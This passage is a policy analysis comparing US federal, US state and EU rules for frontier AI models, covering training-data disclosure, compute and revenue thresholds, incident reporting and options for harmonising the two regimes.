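| US newspaper archive | The paper's domain, if the company took enough from it | The source or owner of the dataset, in general terms |

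In its EU summary, a company that took text from 20 million domains would have to list 10% of them, or two million. A large newspaper would probably be among them, but a small forum or a songwriter's website might not. If the company got the same pages from a public collection such as Common Crawl, it would have to name the collection but not the websites in it. If it had licensed the newspaper's archive, the summary might not mention the newspaper.

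California's questions about copyrighted material and personal information are useful because the EU template has no equivalent yes-or-no questions for each dataset. But the answers will usually be yes, because nearly every large model is trained on some of both. A developer can also describe the source as publicly available web pages, from which the forum member learns very little. xAI sued California over the law in December 2025, arguing among other things that it would force xAI to disclose trade secrets.

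The AI Office can fine a developer over its training data summary, and the office's August requests covered missing summaries. California's AB 2013 sets no penalty, so the state's Attorney General would probably have to enforce it through the Unfair Competition Law.

Szpunar said rightholders could use the EU summary to check whether developers respect their opt-outs. This may work for owners of large websites, who can look for their domain and compare the dates with their robots.txt file. Like Company needed to prove that Google had trained on particular articles, which a list of domains can't show. Some rightholders want courts to presume that a developer used their work unless the developer proves otherwise, but Biga considers such a presumption one of the major barriers to obtaining data.

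The company does not have to state in either document where it stored its copies or trained the model. Getty abandoned its main claims because it could not prove where this had happened.

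## Where the US and EU rules agree and differ

Training-data rules depend largely on where a company copies text and where it sells the model. Safety rules depend more on how much compute the company used, how much money it makes and what the model can do. Each law combines these criteria differently, so the same model can face strict duties in the EU and none in California.

### Three models under four sets of rules

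Suppose three American companies each release a closed model in the United States and the EU in late 2026, and none of them has trained a larger one.

- Model A took 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train. Its developer had $800 million in revenue last year.
- Model B took 2 × 10^26 FLOP. Its developer had $300 million in revenue.
- Model C took only 8 × 10^24 FLOP, about what a dense model with 70 billion parameters needs for 19 trillion tokens. It is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws.

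The table treats Order 14110 as if it were still in force.

| Model | Order 14110 | EU AI Act | California S.B. 53 | Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No: below 10^26 FLOP | Yes: above 10^25 FLOP, so presumed to pose systemic risk | No: below 10^26 FLOP | Only if it meets the cyber benchmark |
| B | Yes: above 10^26 FLOP | Yes: above 10^25 FLOP, so presumed to pose systemic risk | Yes, but mostly basic duties, because revenue is below $500 million | Only if it meets the cyber benchmark |
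| C | No report due: below 10^26 FLOP | Basic duties; stricter ones if the Commission designates it | No: below 10^26 FLOP | Probably, if its developer takes part |

Only the EU clearly imposes safety duties on model A, because its compute is five times the EU threshold but only half the American one. Its developer's revenue makes no difference in California, where the revenue test applies only to companies that have passed the compute test. To contest the EU's presumption, the developer could point out that Grok-3, released in early 2025, took about 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate, nine times as much as model A. But a newer model can do more with less compute, so this comparison alone would not be enough.

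Model B's developer has duties under both California and EU law. S.B. 53's revenue threshold of $500 million only determines which frontier developers count as large, according to Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, although CSIS describes the law as covering only developers that meet the threshold. Model B's developer is below it but must still report critical safety incidents and publish a transparency report. That report doesn't need the risk summaries required of large developers, as the National Law Review explains. S.B. 53's penalties don't apply to the company. In the EU, it has the full set of duties, and its maximum fine would be €15 million, because that is more than 3% of its revenue ($9 million).

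Model C could have met Order 14110's definition of a dual-use foundation model, since it has tens of billions of parameters and dangerous cyber capabilities. Its developer still would not have had to report anything, because the reporting threshold was based only on compute.

Model C's status under the EU rules is less clear. Under Article 51, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, a model poses systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, whatever its compute. Its provider would then have to notify the European Commission without waiting for the Commission to designate the model. But the Act doesn't specify whether a model qualifies if it matches the most advanced models in only one field, such as hacking. Most developers in this position would probably wait to see whether the Commission designated their model.

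### Compute, revenue, designation and capability

With a compute threshold, developers can know before training whether a law will cover them, which they can't with a classified benchmark or a designation by the Commission. But model C, the one most useful to a hacker, ranks last by compute. Compute is also only a loose guide to capability among the largest models. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, xAI pre-trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet Grok 4 didn't seem markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.

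California's revenue test protects companies that might struggle to pay for compliance, but it is a poor measure of danger. Model B used four times as much compute as model A, yet its developer is exempt from most of S.B. 53. A company that can train model B is also not small in the ordinary sense. Epoch AI estimates that Claude 3.7 Sonnet took about 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP to train, and Anthropic's comments suggest that this cost a few tens of millions of dollars. At the same cost per FLOP, model B would have cost well over $100 million. A start-up can spend that much of its investors' money before it has many customers.

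The EU can deal with a model like C by designating it, but only if someone notices it. One criterion for designation is the number of users, and a hacking model with a few hundred customers would look harmless by that measure. The EU can also add thresholds alongside the one for compute without passing a new law, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024).

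California is less flexible. CSIS reports that an earlier version of S.B. 53 would have had the Attorney General propose ways to manage dangerous smaller developers, but covering them would still have required new legislation. According to the law firm ZwillGen, the final law acknowledges that smaller systems may pose risks and provides for a yearly review of its definitions. Gluck notes that it also encourages developers to report incidents involving models below the threshold, but the developers of A and C are not required to do so.

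Order 14409's cyber test fits model C best. It would not cover a model of the same size that was as capable in biology as model C is in cybersecurity, but the Commission could designate that model as posing systemic risk.

### How many models pass each threshold

Using Epoch AI's data, CSIS counted three models above 10^26 FLOP in May 2026 (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and around fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. By these estimates, the EU threshold of 10^25 would cover about six times as many models as the American threshold of 10^26.

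These numbers are uncertain. Epoch AI's older list, from mid-2025, already had 33 models at or above 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI estimated GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25, below the American threshold, and speculatively put Claude Opus 4, which is not among CSIS's three, above it at 1.5 × 10^26. It rated only nine of the 33 estimates as high-precision and named 22 more models that it couldn't confidently place below 10^25.

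Epoch AI's estimates of a model's compute from its benchmark scores are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. If an outside estimate for model A were 5 × 10^25 FLOP, the true figure could therefore be 1.1 × 10^26. That would make its developer a large frontier developer under California's S.B. 53, subject to all of the law's duties.

Anthropic's compliance framework for S.B. 53 also suggests that three is too low, because the law requires such a framework only from a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model above 10^26 FLOP.

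In May 2025, Epoch AI projected about 10 models above 10^26 FLOP by 2027 in its conservative scenario and 80 in its aggressive one. If the count of three was roughly right, developers scaled up far more slowly than expected. Transformer reports that they invested heavily in more efficient algorithms, which would explain some of the gap, and secrecy about compute probably explains some of it too. Developers have released several stronger models since May 2026, so the current number is almost certainly higher.

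Both thresholds will cover many more models if training compute keeps growing. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. Epoch AI's median projection is more than 200 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2030, so the American threshold would stop covering only frontier models just about a year after the European one.

### The rules side by side

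| | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California, New York and Illinois | Order 14110 (until January 2025) | Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Act binding, Code voluntary | Binding; New York and Illinois from 1 January 2027 | Binding | Voluntary |
| Trigger | More than 10^25 FLOP, or designation | More than 10^26 FLOP; most duties also require revenue above $500 million | More than 10^26 FLOP for most models | Classified test of cyber capability |
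| Risks covered | Weapons, loss of control, cyber offence and manipulation, plus other risks to health, safety, rights and society | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, through weapons, autonomous crime or loss of control | Serious risks to security, the economy or public health | Cyberattacks |
| Recipient of the information | AI Office | The public, and state bodies for incidents and internal use | Commerce Department | NSA and other federal agencies |
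| What the public sees | Training-data summary; safety summaries only where necessary | Safety frameworks and transparency reports; in Illinois, redacted audits | Nothing | Nothing |
| Incident deadlines | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days in California, 72 hours in the others; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | None | None |
| Outside evaluation | Code requires it, with exceptions | Disclosure of any outside evaluation; yearly compliance audit in Illinois from 2028 | Not required | Government testing, if the developer agrees |
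| Sanction | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; restriction or recall of the model | Fines of up to $1 million for a first violation | Penalties under the Defense Production Act | None |

The public sees more safety information under California's law than under the EU's. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that California requires companies to publish transparency reports on their websites, while the EU has them send similar information to regulators. The same difference applies to safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) argues that public assessment of frameworks helps not only regulators but also investors, who can judge their exposure to AI risks, and firms that build on a model, which can see what liabilities they might inherit. The EU's AI Office gets a much more detailed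 account than anyone in California, but those investors and firms can't read it.

### Agreement on how to govern, disagreement on what

CSIS compared nine frameworks as they stood in June 2026: six state bills, the EU Code's Safety and Security chapter, the commitments AI companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul, and a proposal by Anthropic. It found broad agreement that developers should write a safety framework, publish at least part of it, and assess and reduce their models' risks. Nearly all the frameworks also call for security measures, such as protecting model weights from theft.

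All nine frameworks agree, but this is less impressive than it sounds because states borrowed from each other's bills, only three of the six state bills have become law, and companies wrote or helped negotiate two of the remaining frameworks. CSIS also left out both federal orders, and Order 14409 does not call for developers to take any of the four measures.

The shared labels also cover different duties. Under the EU Code, a company must test its model to a set standard and can't go ahead if it finds the risks unacceptable. Gluck notes that neither S.B. 53 nor New York's law explicitly requires any specific test. According to CSIS, New York's bill originally required outside review and California's included the requirement from July 2025, but lawmakers removed it from both before the final text.

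The frameworks cover different developers, models, risks and levels of harm. The state laws limit catastrophic risk to disasters, while the EU also covers large-scale manipulation and violations of fundamental rights. Suppose a criminal uses model B to shut down a hospital's computers and 20 patients die. If the hospital is in Lyon, the EU Code gives the developer at most ten days to report the deaths. If it is in San Diego, the developer probably has nothing to report, because the death toll is below California's threshold and the criminal was directing the model.

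Companies had already written down many of the measures in the EU Code. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025), an Oxford study, compared the safety measures in the Code's third draft with public documents from over a dozen companies, including safety frameworks and model cards. For most measures, it found relevant passages from at least five companies.

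CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, seems to disagree, writing that the Code's safety chapter goes "far beyond current industry practices". Both findings can be true, because a passage can be relevant to a measure and still promise much less than the measure does, and five companies out of more than a dozen is a minority. Stelling and colleagues did not mean their comparison as a test of legal compliance. Assessments of how well companies manage risk have been much less favourable. CSIS cites ratings by SaferAI, in which the best company scored 34%, and a 2025 index in which the Future of Life Institute found that only three of seven firms reported substantive tests for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks. The Code mostly calls for companies to do familiar things more thoroughly than they had been.

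### Is the US voluntary and the EU mandatory?

This common description is accurate for Order 14409 and the AI Act. Developers can ignore the order without breaking the law, but the European Commission can fine them for ignoring Article 55 of the Act. Anthropic kept Mythos from general release in April 2026, but CSIS notes that no authority could have forced it to, and another company might have chosen differently.

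State laws in the United States are binding. From January 2027, a large developer will need a disclosure statement on file to operate a frontier model in Illinois, and the state can charge $1,000 for each day without one, according to METR. This requirement is closer to the EU's notification duty than to anything in Order 14409. The federal government has also used binding rules. Order 14110 required reports before the EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models applied.

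The EU imposes binding duties, but much of its supervision is cooperative. The European Commission said it would still prefer compliance dialogues after its enforcement powers took effect, and by early December 2026 it had not opened a formal investigation into OpenAI or Anthropic. The US order is voluntary, but by then the US government had used export-control law to make Anthropic withdraw two models within hours.

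The EU imposes general duties on developers and enforces them gradually. The US federal government imposes few general duties but can intervene suddenly under other laws. Developers therefore face more paperwork in the EU and more uncertainty in the US. The US framework may not stay voluntary. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), the law firm Skadden says it thinks the framework could become a foundation for more substantial federal oversight.

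### National security and the internal market

Order 14409 first rejects "overly burdensome regulation," then presents advanced AI as both a source of national strength and a security problem. The Congressional Research Service says the order treats AI as a strategic asset and an emerging attack vector. The order tells officials to help federal agencies, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. Officials would therefore want to examine model C partly because they want Americans to use it.

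The EU wrote the AI Act as a product law for its internal market, where goods and services move freely between member states. According to a European Commission FAQ (2025), legislation was needed for this market to work well while addressing AI's benefits and risks. The definition of systemic risk, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 52 Procedure*, covers significant effects on the EU market caused by a model's reach or by harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. A developer that meets the Act's conditions can offer its model in every member state.

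Part of this difference comes from the legal powers each side had. The EU based the Act mainly on its treaty power over the internal market, and the Act leaves national security to the member states. Biden based the reporting duty on a defence statute, so he had to connect it to national defence. The two sides' practical concerns overlap more than their stated purposes, since the EU Code also covers weapons and cyberattacks, and other parts of Order 14110 dealt with bias and fraud.

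The different purposes of the US and EU rules still affect what officials do. The AI Office mainly considers whether the provider has reduced the risk, and the same duties apply to a provider in Texas as to one in Paris. American security officials also care about who can use the model, which is why the June 2026 directive depended on nationality, while nothing in the AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models does. If someone used model C to manipulate an election, the AI Office could investigate, but the manipulation would not affect whether the model met the NSA's cyber benchmark.

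The state laws don't fit either purpose very well. They are mainly meant to prevent disasters, and California's incident reports go to the office that coordinates the response to earthquakes and wildfires.

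## Ways to make the two regimes work together

A developer that sells the same model in California and the EU has to explain its safety measures to both. The US and the EU could reduce this duplication without adopting the same law, and some ways of doing so require much less trust than others.

### Four degrees of alignment

Governments have tried each of these options in other fields:

- **Identical rules:** Switzerland applies the EU's aviation safety rules under a treaty, so a Swiss airline meets the same requirements as a German one.
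- **Mutual recognition:** American and European regulators rely on each other's inspections of drug factories, so a factory in Ohio doesn't normally need to pass both.
- **One-sided acceptance:** Great Britain accepts many products that carry the EU's CE safety mark, but the EU doesn't accept the British equivalent.
- **A shared reporting format:** A company with a new medicine can organise its applications to the American and European regulators in the same way. Only the first of the five parts differs by region, and each regulator makes its own decision.

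The EU and the US signed their first agreement on drug factory inspections in 1998, but the US did not recognise inspectors from every EU country until 2019. Each side still decides which medicines to approve. AI regulators are much further from mutual recognition, because the US has no binding federal safety rules for frontier models that the EU could recognise. A shared reporting format would be easier to agree on, because neither side would have to trust the other's judgement.

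### The Hiroshima code and its questionnaire

The G7, a group of large advanced economies, came closest to creating a shared format through the Hiroshima AI Process, which it launched in 2023 under Japan's presidency. The process produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The code's 11 actions include reducing risks before release, sharing information about incidents and protecting systems from attack.

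The G7 then asked the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, for a way to monitor whether companies follow the code. The OECD opened an online questionnaire in February 2025. It has 39 questions in seven sections, according to *広島AIプロセス「報告枠組み」参加に向けた手引き* (2026), a guide from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications for companies that want to take part.

The original questions in the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* range from red-teaming and insider threats to support for the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. They concern a company's general practices. A company doesn't have to give test results for a particular model or describe a particular incident, so its answers can't replace an EU model report or a Californian transparency report.

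Companies answered the first version of the form in free text. In its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), for example, OpenAI answered the question on classifying risks by describing its existing Preparedness Framework. Hersey's *A hint of an AI ‘Brussels effect’* (2025) reported that the answers varied widely, partly because the form had so little structure. The OECD (2025) concluded from the first round that many organisations were developing more sophisticated ways to assess and reduce risks, but it relied on the organisations' own accounts.

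Version 2.0 of the OECD's reporting form, launched on 28 May 2026, combines multiple-choice and written answers, which should make reports easier to compare. It also has separate questions for model developers, application developers and firms that use AI, and now covers AI agents (OECD, 2026).

By 19 November 2026 the OECD had listed 60 reports, 25 from before the revision and 35 from after it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft reported in both rounds. Mistral AI had pledged to use the new version but was not yet on the list. The list also includes a Korean preparatory school and the operator of the Paris metro. The OECD doesn't verify the reports, and it warns that taking part is not equivalent to complying with any other framework. The questionnaire therefore gives organizations a common set of questions to answer, but no regulator has to accept the answers.

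### Common terms, tests and standards

The EU and the Biden administration also worked on a common vocabulary through the Trade and Technology Council, a forum for ministers that they set up in 2021. Its experts published definitions of 65 AI terms in 2023 and extended the list in April 2024, but the list had no legal force. Meanwhile, the AI Act and Order 14110 used different terms for much the same models.

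Cooperation on testing has lasted longer. In November 2024 the US founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which has ten members, including the EU, Britain, Japan and Kenya. The members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025, and Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The network develops methods for testing models, but it can't approve them or impose rules.

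In February 2026 the members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published a list of practices they agreed on for automated evaluations, in which software runs and scores the tests. In July they published their first full guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), mainly for outside evaluators. The guidance covers choosing suitable tests, making results comparable, getting a model to perform as well as it can, and keeping proper logs, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

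Two institutes could publish very different scores for the same model, without either making a mistake, if they count attempts differently. Suppose a model succeeds at a hacking task in 10% of attempts. If evaluators give it ten independent attempts and count any success as a pass, it passes 65% of the time (1 − 0.9^10). If CAISI and the AI Office agreed on a method, a company could run one test and give the result to both. Each would still have to decide for itself what score is too dangerous.

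The network's members don't all have the same reasons for taking part. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) describes CAISI's aims as promoting innovation, reflecting American values and countering authoritarian influence. The AI Office would probably describe its own aims differently, but the two can still agree on testing details such as how many attempts a model gets at a task.

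Formal standards are another way to share methods. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, covers how an organisation manages its AI work, and companies can hire an auditor to certify that they meet it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* draws on this standard and on NIST's voluntary guidance. A certificate shows that a company has suitable procedures, but it doesn't show that the company's latest model is safe. The EU's standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, have concentrated on high-risk systems, so frontier developers have had to rely on the Code of Practice.

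### California's clause on federal rules

S.B. 53 contains a form of one-sided acceptance. California's Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are substantially equivalent to the state's, or stricter. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal standard instead, and it violates S.B. 53 if it doesn't. Even voluntary federal guidance could therefore bind a company that chose to follow it.

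The clause has had no practical effect so far because there is no federal rule on reporting frontier AI incidents for the office to designate. It also doesn't cover safety frameworks or transparency reports, and it applies only to federal rules, so California can't use it to accept the EU code.

State legislators could extend the clause to foreign rules. The EU code would meet California's test in most respects, since it covers more kinds of incident and its usual deadlines are at least as short as California's. But it has no equivalent of California's 24-hour deadline for incidents that put lives in imminent danger, so legislators would probably want to keep that requirement.

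### Why did the rules converge?

A common explanation for similar rules is the Brussels effect, a term coined by the law professor Anu Bradford. Companies apply the EU's strict rules everywhere if the EU market is too large to leave and making separate products for each market costs too much. They may then ask other governments to adopt the same rules, so that their competitors have to follow them too.

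There is some evidence of this in AI. Hersey noted that companies in the first Hiroshima round emphasised the influence of EU legislation on how they govern AI. OpenAI also uses one document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, as both the safety framework that S.B. 53 requires and the public summary of the framework it keeps under the EU code. The document includes harmful manipulation, a risk that California's law doesn't cover.

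CSIS doubts that the EU exported its regulatory approach. The first influential document was Biden's Executive Order 14110, which supplied the compute threshold that most state bills use and that EU negotiators took as a benchmark. After that, many people worked on several of the rules at once. Yoshua Bengio supported California's S.B. 1047 and then chaired a working group on the EU code. Stanford researcher Rishi Bommasani was vice-chair of the code's transparency group and co-wrote the report that California's governor commissioned after vetoing S.B. 1047. The same few companies and many of the same civil society groups commented on nearly all the proposals.

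The timing supports CSIS, and so does S.B. 1047. The bill called for developers to be able to shut their models down completely, a measure that EU legislators never seriously considered, so that idea can't have come from Brussels. But shared experts only explain why similar ideas reached different legislatures, not which ideas became law. CSIS's comparison suggests that companies had a large influence on that, because the modest measures that mirrored industry practice passed and most of the stricter ones failed.

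The Brussels effect explains some company decisions better than others. An EU rule on training, such as the one on copyright opt-outs, could change the model that Americans use. But if only one regulator requires a report or an update, a developer can easily produce it for that regulator alone. OpenAI's framework, for example, applies the duty to update model reports only to models subject to the AI Act. The EU is therefore likely to influence American users more through rules on training than through rules on reporting.

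### What stands in the way

US rules are unstable, so EU officials could spend years negotiating an agreement over rules that no longer exist when it takes effect. Any arrangement based on an executive order could end when the next president takes office, as Executive Order 14110 did. State laws last longer, but the Constitution bars states from making treaties, and Congress may override their frontier AI laws.

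Secrecy is a problem even while the rules last. If the NSA finds that a model falls below its classified cyber threshold, the AI Office can't see the test questions, the model's score or the threshold. The Office would have to take the result on trust, but the AI Act requires providers to give it evidence.

American secrecy laws could also conflict with European reporting duties. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) has a national security exception for model reports but not for incident reports, which a company can redact only to comply with other EU law. An American developer whose incident involved classified information might therefore have to break either its promise to the EU or a US secrecy law.

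Regulators also can't freely share companies' confidential information. California's officials may send incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but S.B. 53 doesn't mention foreign regulators. The AI Act lets the Commission share confidential information with a foreign regulator only under an agreement that keeps it confidential. American and European medicines regulators have such agreements, so this obstacle is easier to remove than the others.

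The two sides would also have to settle substantive differences. EU rules cover risks that the American rules leave out, such as large-scale manipulation, and European opt-outs from AI training can conflict with what American copyright law allows.

Trade disputes make it harder for the two regimes to work together. In July 2026 the EU fined Google $1 billion under the Digital Markets Act, its competition law for large platforms, and Trump threatened "substantial" tariffs in response, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The fine was unrelated to the AI Act, but the two companies the Commission has questioned about the July incidents, OpenAI and Anthropic, are both American. The Commission could accept American tests to avoid tariffs rather than because they show that a model is safe.

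### The case for harmonising and the objections

Supporters of common rules usually argue first that they would save companies money, which could go into making the models safer. This argument is strongest for common tests, because testing costs much more than paying lawyers and engineers to explain the same safeguards twice. OpenAI's combined framework is only about 20 pages long, so the duplicated writing can't be a large expense for a company of its size. A company can report the same test results to several regulators if they accept the same methods. If each regulator insisted on its own 20-day outside evaluation, a company that ran them one after another would delay its release by a month.

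The United States and the European Union don't need identical rules just because models cross borders. Cars and food cross borders too, and countries regulate them differently because their voters accept different risks. An American law against manipulation by AI could also conflict with the First Amendment, which protects free speech. Warnings, however, do need to cross borders quickly. If someone steals a model's weights in Texas and uses them against a hospital in Lyon, French officials need to know about the theft, whether or not Texas has the same law as France.

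Supporters of harmonisation also argue that differences between the rules encourage developers to avoid the stricter ones. This is less of a problem than in tax law, because a developer can't escape the AI Act by moving its headquarters. It has to keep the model out of Europe, as Meta did with some Llama models that could read images. That may deprive Europeans of a useful product without protecting them from people who use the model elsewhere. But harmonising American and European rules wouldn't affect a developer in China that released dangerous weights.

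Governments can also learn from the differences between their rules. If every legislature had copied California's definition of an incident, all their laws would have the gap that the Hugging Face attack exposed. CSIS calls the states test beds for this reason. From 2028, for example, legislators can compare companies' conduct in Illinois, which will require audits, with their conduct under laws that don't. The comparison will be imperfect because the same companies operate everywhere, and outsiders can't compare reports that regulators keep confidential.

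A common rule could also be weak. CSIS describes the measures with the widest support as the "minimum common denominator" that stakeholders would accept. If the US and the EU negotiated a single set of duties now, the EU would probably have to give up much of its broader list of risks, and perhaps the requirement for outside evaluators. Sharing test methods and report formats first makes more sense, because it removes much of the duplicated work without weakening any duties.

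### A single incident report

Incident reports are a good place to start because they are short and urgent. In draft guidance on high-risk systems, the European Commission (2025) said it would try to align incident monitoring with the OECD's AI incident reporting framework "wherever possible". That guidance doesn't cover general-purpose models, but the Commission published a separate template for them on 4 November 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents* notes that the template follows the fields in the Code of Practice.

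California requires much less: the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. A company could meet both sets of requirements with the form sketched here.

| Field | EU AI Office | California | Do the two sides still disagree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage of the report | First report, updates and a final report | First report, which the developer may amend | No |
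| Dates | Start and end of the incident | Date of the incident | No |
| Description | The model, the chain of events, the harm and the victims | A short, plain statement | No |
| Evidence and response | Evidence of the model's role, the company's response and its advice to authorities | Not required | No; California could ignore the extra detail |
| Cause | Analysis of the cause and any related near misses, by the final report | Not required | No; the same applies |
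| Internal use | No separate field | Required | Yes, over whether the duty covers unreleased models |
| Why it qualifies | Four groups of serious incidents | Four kinds of critical safety incident | Yes |
| Deadline | 2 to 15 days | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Yes |
| Confidentiality | Redactions only to comply with other EU law | Exempt from the public records law | Yes |

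The form needs a field showing whether a report is initial, intermediate or final, which act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* points out one would expect in the Commission's template. Both sides should also ask when the company discovered the incident, because their deadlines run from that date, not from when the incident happened.

Companies can deal with the different deadlines themselves. A developer that always reported within two days, and within 24 hours when lives were in imminent danger, would meet every deadline in the EU code and the three state laws. In its first report, the developer might give little more than a description and a list of what it didn't yet know, which the EU code allows.

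The dispute over which incidents qualify is harder to resolve. After discussions in Athens, The Future Society (2026) found that definitions of AI incidents were inconsistent and unclear. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) define incidents broadly, including events that could have caused harm but didn't. They also list a reporting system's goal as one of seven choices its designers have to make. California's goal is narrower than the EU's, so a single definition would give one of them too many reports or too few.

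A shared incident form can have a separate box for each law, so the two laws don't need to define an incident the same way. The company can tick one box, both or neither. If a thief copied the weights of a model already on sale in Europe and nobody was hurt, the company would tick only the EU's box.

The company could still voluntarily send California a copy, but that would be a legal risk. S.B. 53 exempts reports of critical safety incidents from the public records law, and a theft that harmed nobody probably isn't such an incident. California would have to extend the exemption to voluntary reports before many companies would send them. The form could also include a box in which the company agrees to let the two regulators discuss its report, so that they could check whether it had given them both the same account.
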